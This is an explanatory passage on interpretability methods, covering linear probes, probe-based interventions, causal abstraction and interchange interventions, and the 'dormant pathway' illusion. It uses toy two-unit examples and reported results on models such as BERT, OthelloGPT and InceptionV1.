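The two units can also store stripes in a way that no linear probe can read. Let s and n each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₁ = s × n and x₂ = n. As with the bright and dark halves of an image patch earlier, a linear probe does no better than guessing, but two ReLU units in the next layer can compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when s = 1 and 0 when s = −1. The network can therefore use the stripe information from this layer, but a researcher who relied on linear probes would not think to test whether it does.

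In a less extreme case, a direction can have a large effect when intervened on without accurately measuring any feature. In the original example, projecting onto the pattern a = (1, 0) gives x₁, which has a correlation of only 0.71 with stripes, while projecting onto the probe's direction gives a correlation of 1.

Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Qwen3-VL-8B, another model trained on text and images. Removing the direction between text and images had a far larger effect than removing any of 100 random directions. But a probe limited to this direction distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with only 54% accuracy, while probes limited to random directions averaged 82.5%. A probe that used all the activations scored 100%, so the information was linearly readable. A direction can therefore have a large effect when removed and still separate two tasks poorly.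 These results don't contradict each other, because the direction was never meant to separate navigation from logic.

### A second copy

Now give the original layer a third unit, x₃ = s, and suppose that the network chooses "zebra" whenever the score

(x₁ − x₂) + x₃

is positive. The score is 2s. Removing either copy of s reduces it to s, which has the same sign, so the network gives the same answer for every image. A researcher who measured accuracy after each removal would conclude that stripes don't matter, but one who measured the score would see it fall by half each time.

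Copies of the same information may also be in different layers or paths, which causes the same problem as single units that can replace each other. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Emu3 has such copies, because removing the direction in its early layers and in its late layers damaged nearly the same tasks (correlation 0.97). But the effect in the late layers disappeared when they calculated the direction from real photographs instead of random image codes. In BAGEL, they removed the direction for the generation path and then amplified 16 directions in the understanding path. Accuracy recovered by 6.9 points on spatial tasks, but also rose by 5.1 points on the others. Neither result is convincing evidence of a second copy of specifically spatial information.

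### How reliable are interventions based on probes?

Suppose again that s can only be 1 or −1, with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it is 1 or −1 for every possible input. Projecting out w makes the difference 0. The later layers were trained only on differences of 1 and −1, so their response to 0 may reveal little about how they use s.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues studied this problem in BERT. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a missing verb. In a sentence about a boy with keys, the verb must agree with "boy", not with "keys". The interventions were meant to change the subject's grammatical number in BERT's activations without changing the other noun's.

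Canby and colleagues measured the results with separate probes, trained on different sentences. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity is how little it changed the other one. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does to the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
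|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches it, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes it, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes it from a small set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

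No method was both complete and selective, and the two-unit layer shows why this is difficult. INLP fits a probe, projects out its direction and repeats this on what remains. The first round would leave 20% of the variance in s readable, so INLP would find another direction, (1, 1), and project that out too. This would remove all the stripes, but also all the contrast, because the layer would have no directions left.

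INLP removes the distinction between singular and plural from the activations, while AlterRep uses the same classifiers to move the activations to the other side of the boundary. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep scored so much better because the switched activations correspond to a real sentence, with "boys" instead of "boy". No English sentence has a subject with no number. They therefore consider removal itself to be the problem, not just the two removal methods they tested.

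But the probes that measured completeness weren't trained on activations without a number either, so some of the low scores may come from the measurement, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. The problem may also be smaller for many visual concepts. A noun must be singular or plural, but many photographs have no stripes, so a vision network's training already includes examples without them.

In BERT, nonlinear interventions were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. This might mean that the earlier layers represent grammatical number less linearly, although the experiment doesn't test that directly. If the same is true of vision networks, intervening on a linear direction would be less reliable in the middle of InceptionV1 than at mixed5b.

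More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's answers more. A weak effect may just mean that the intervention didn't work, so researchers should check whether the property changed before concluding that the network doesn't use it. The study covers only one model and two properties with two values each, so its exact scores probably won't apply to other networks.

### Editing a board game

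Probe directions sometimes work very well for interventions. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. It learned to predict which moves are legal next from lists of moves alone, without any picture or description of the board.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) fitted a linear probe for each board square to predict whether the square was empty, held the current player's disc, or held the opponent's disc. The probes were 99% accurate. To test whether the model uses this information, they chose an occupied square, flipped or removed its disc, and worked out which moves would be legal on the new board. They then scaled the probe's direction for the square's new state to length α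 and added it to the model's activations.

If the model uses this representation of the board to choose moves, editing the representation should change its predictions to the moves that are legal on the edited board. The predictions changed this way almost perfectly in tests on 1,000 positions, even when the researchers edited several squares at once. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the rules of the game determine in advance which of the 64 squares should become legal moves, and general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the right ones.

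However, Lee and colleagues made the change in every layer and tried ten strengths, from α = 0.25 to 2.5, for each test position, which gave the intervention more chances to succeed. The near-perfect results therefore show that almost every position has a strength that works, but that strength may differ between positions. Repeating the test with random directions and the same choice of strengths would show how much the choice helped.

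Adding a probe's weights worked here, even though it gave the wrong answer in the two-unit example. A filter and its pattern have the same direction if all the units vary equally and independently, and in less ideal cases they can still be close enough for the intervention to work. The test on legal moves can detect when the two differ too much, because a bad direction would also change squares that should stay the same.

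Lee and colleagues also fitted a second kind of probe. It learns a representation for each square, another for each state and a rule for combining them, whereas the first probe learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state. The second probe has 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, but it was also 99% accurate, and interventions based on it also worked almost perfectly. The experiments therefore show that OthelloGPT uses information about the board, but not which probe's description is closer to what it computes, so Lee and colleagues don't claim that it builds its board in the way the second probe describes.

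### Causal abstraction

Showing how a network uses a feature requires a more specific prediction. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts proposed a framework for this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down a simple model of the computation and links each of its variables to some of the network's activations. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model and changing the linked activations in the network always have matching effects.

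The usual test is an interchange intervention, which takes four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run it on the base again, but replace the activations linked to one variable with their values from the source.
3. Make the same replacement in the simple model and calculate what the output should be.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Swapping activations could test a simple model of unit 447 of mixed4c, the suspected car detector in InceptionV1, in which the unit responds when there are windows above wheels. The base is a photograph of a car with its wheels painted over, and the source is the original photograph. Copying the activations of the wheel detector, unit 373 of mixed4b, from the source to the base should restore much of unit 447's response. Copying them from a photograph of an upside-down car should not, because the wheels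 would be above the windows. A model in which the position of the wheels doesn't matter would predict a recovery in both cases, so the second swap can tell the two models apart.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than an ablation, where we usually predict only that the output will get worse. The replacement values come from real inputs, although combining them with the rest of the base may produce something unusual. This risk is smaller when the two inputs differ in only one property. Canby and colleagues note that methods for interchange interventions typically train on such pairs, whereas probe-based interventions don't need them. These pairs are easy to make for timestamps, but much harder to make for a property such as "dog-like".

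Passing the test supports a simple model only as far as the swaps distinguish it from other models. If all the base and source photographs show upright cars, the experiment can't show whether the position of the wheels matters.

### When swapping a direction misleads

An interchange intervention can replace whole units or only the component of the activations along some direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), warned that replacing only the component can make a network seem to use that direction for a feature when it doesn't.

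In the two-unit layer, a base image with s = 1 and n = 1 has activations (2, 1). Swapping in the component along w = (1, −1) from a source image with s = −1 moves these activations by −w, to (1, 2). The probe's output becomes −1, as intended, but y also changes from 1 to 2. The network therefore seems to use stripes, although y = x₂ contains no information about them.

The direction w is the sum of (1, 0), which varies with stripes but doesn't affect the next layer, and (0, −1), which affects the next layer but doesn't vary with stripes. Swapping along w measures the difference in stripes using both units and then writes half of it into the second unit. Makelov and colleagues call the second part a dormant pathway, which the intervention activates. They built an example by hand and found others in language models, on tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name.

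One check is to repeat the swap using only the part of the direction that affects the next layer. In the example, this replaces the base's x₂ with the source's. If the two images differ only in their stripes, these values are equal, so y doesn't change. If stripes had a real effect on y, y would still change.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would find sensible. They also blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The objection to the definition is reasonable, since features spread over several units often have parts that the next layer doesn't use, and this alone doesn't make a direction misleading. But the swap along w still gives the wrong answer, as simple arithmetic shows. Makelov and colleagues had not rejected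 such interventions altogether, and they gave an example of one that succeeded where earlier work had already located the feature.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. An algorithm that searches thousands of dimensions for the direction with the largest effect could easily combine a part the network ignores with one that is normally dormant, so a large effect alone is weak evidence. The result would be more convincing if the direction also worked on new kinds of input and produced activations that resemble real ones.

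### Evidence for three different claims

Researchers often say that a network "represents" a feature without specifying whether they mean that the information is present, that it affects the output, or that it does so through a particular computation. Each claim needs different evidence. For stripes at some layer of InceptionV1, it would be:

| Claim | Evidence for it | A result that would count against it |
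|---|---|---|
| Stripes are encoded | A probe detects stripes in new kinds of photographs, and does clearly better than a probe on raw pixels or an untrained network | Even flexible nonlinear probes fail, given enough examples |
| The network uses them | Changing the activations as stripes in an image would change them affects the zebra score, more than equally large changes in other directions | Nothing happens, although separate probes confirm that the stripes changed everywhere they could be read |
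| The network uses them in this way | A simple model correctly predicts the results of many swaps, including some for which rival models make different predictions | The swaps regularly have results that the simple model doesn't predict |

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a layer does not encode a feature, unless the question is only whether a single filter in the next layer could detect that feature.

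To test whether the network uses stripe information, the best starting point is probably a set of paired images, such as the same horse with and without painted stripes. These pairs show how stripes change the activations, without relying on a probe's weights or on other differences between zebras and horses. The researcher can then apply only that change at one layer and measure the zebra score. If the score rises when the image changes but not when the layer changes, the information may reach the output through other activations, or the applied change may be incomplete.

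To claim that a network uses a concept in a particular way, we need a model of that use that could turn out to be wrong. For example, suppose one model is that stripes raise the zebra score only on something shaped like a horse, and another is that they raise it by the same amount everywhere. The first predicts that adding stripes will raise the score for a horse but not for a sofa, while the second predicts a rise for both. A probe could be equally accurate under either model, and removing stripes from photographs of zebras could lower the score by the same amount, so of these tests, only adding stripes to the sofa would distinguish the two models.
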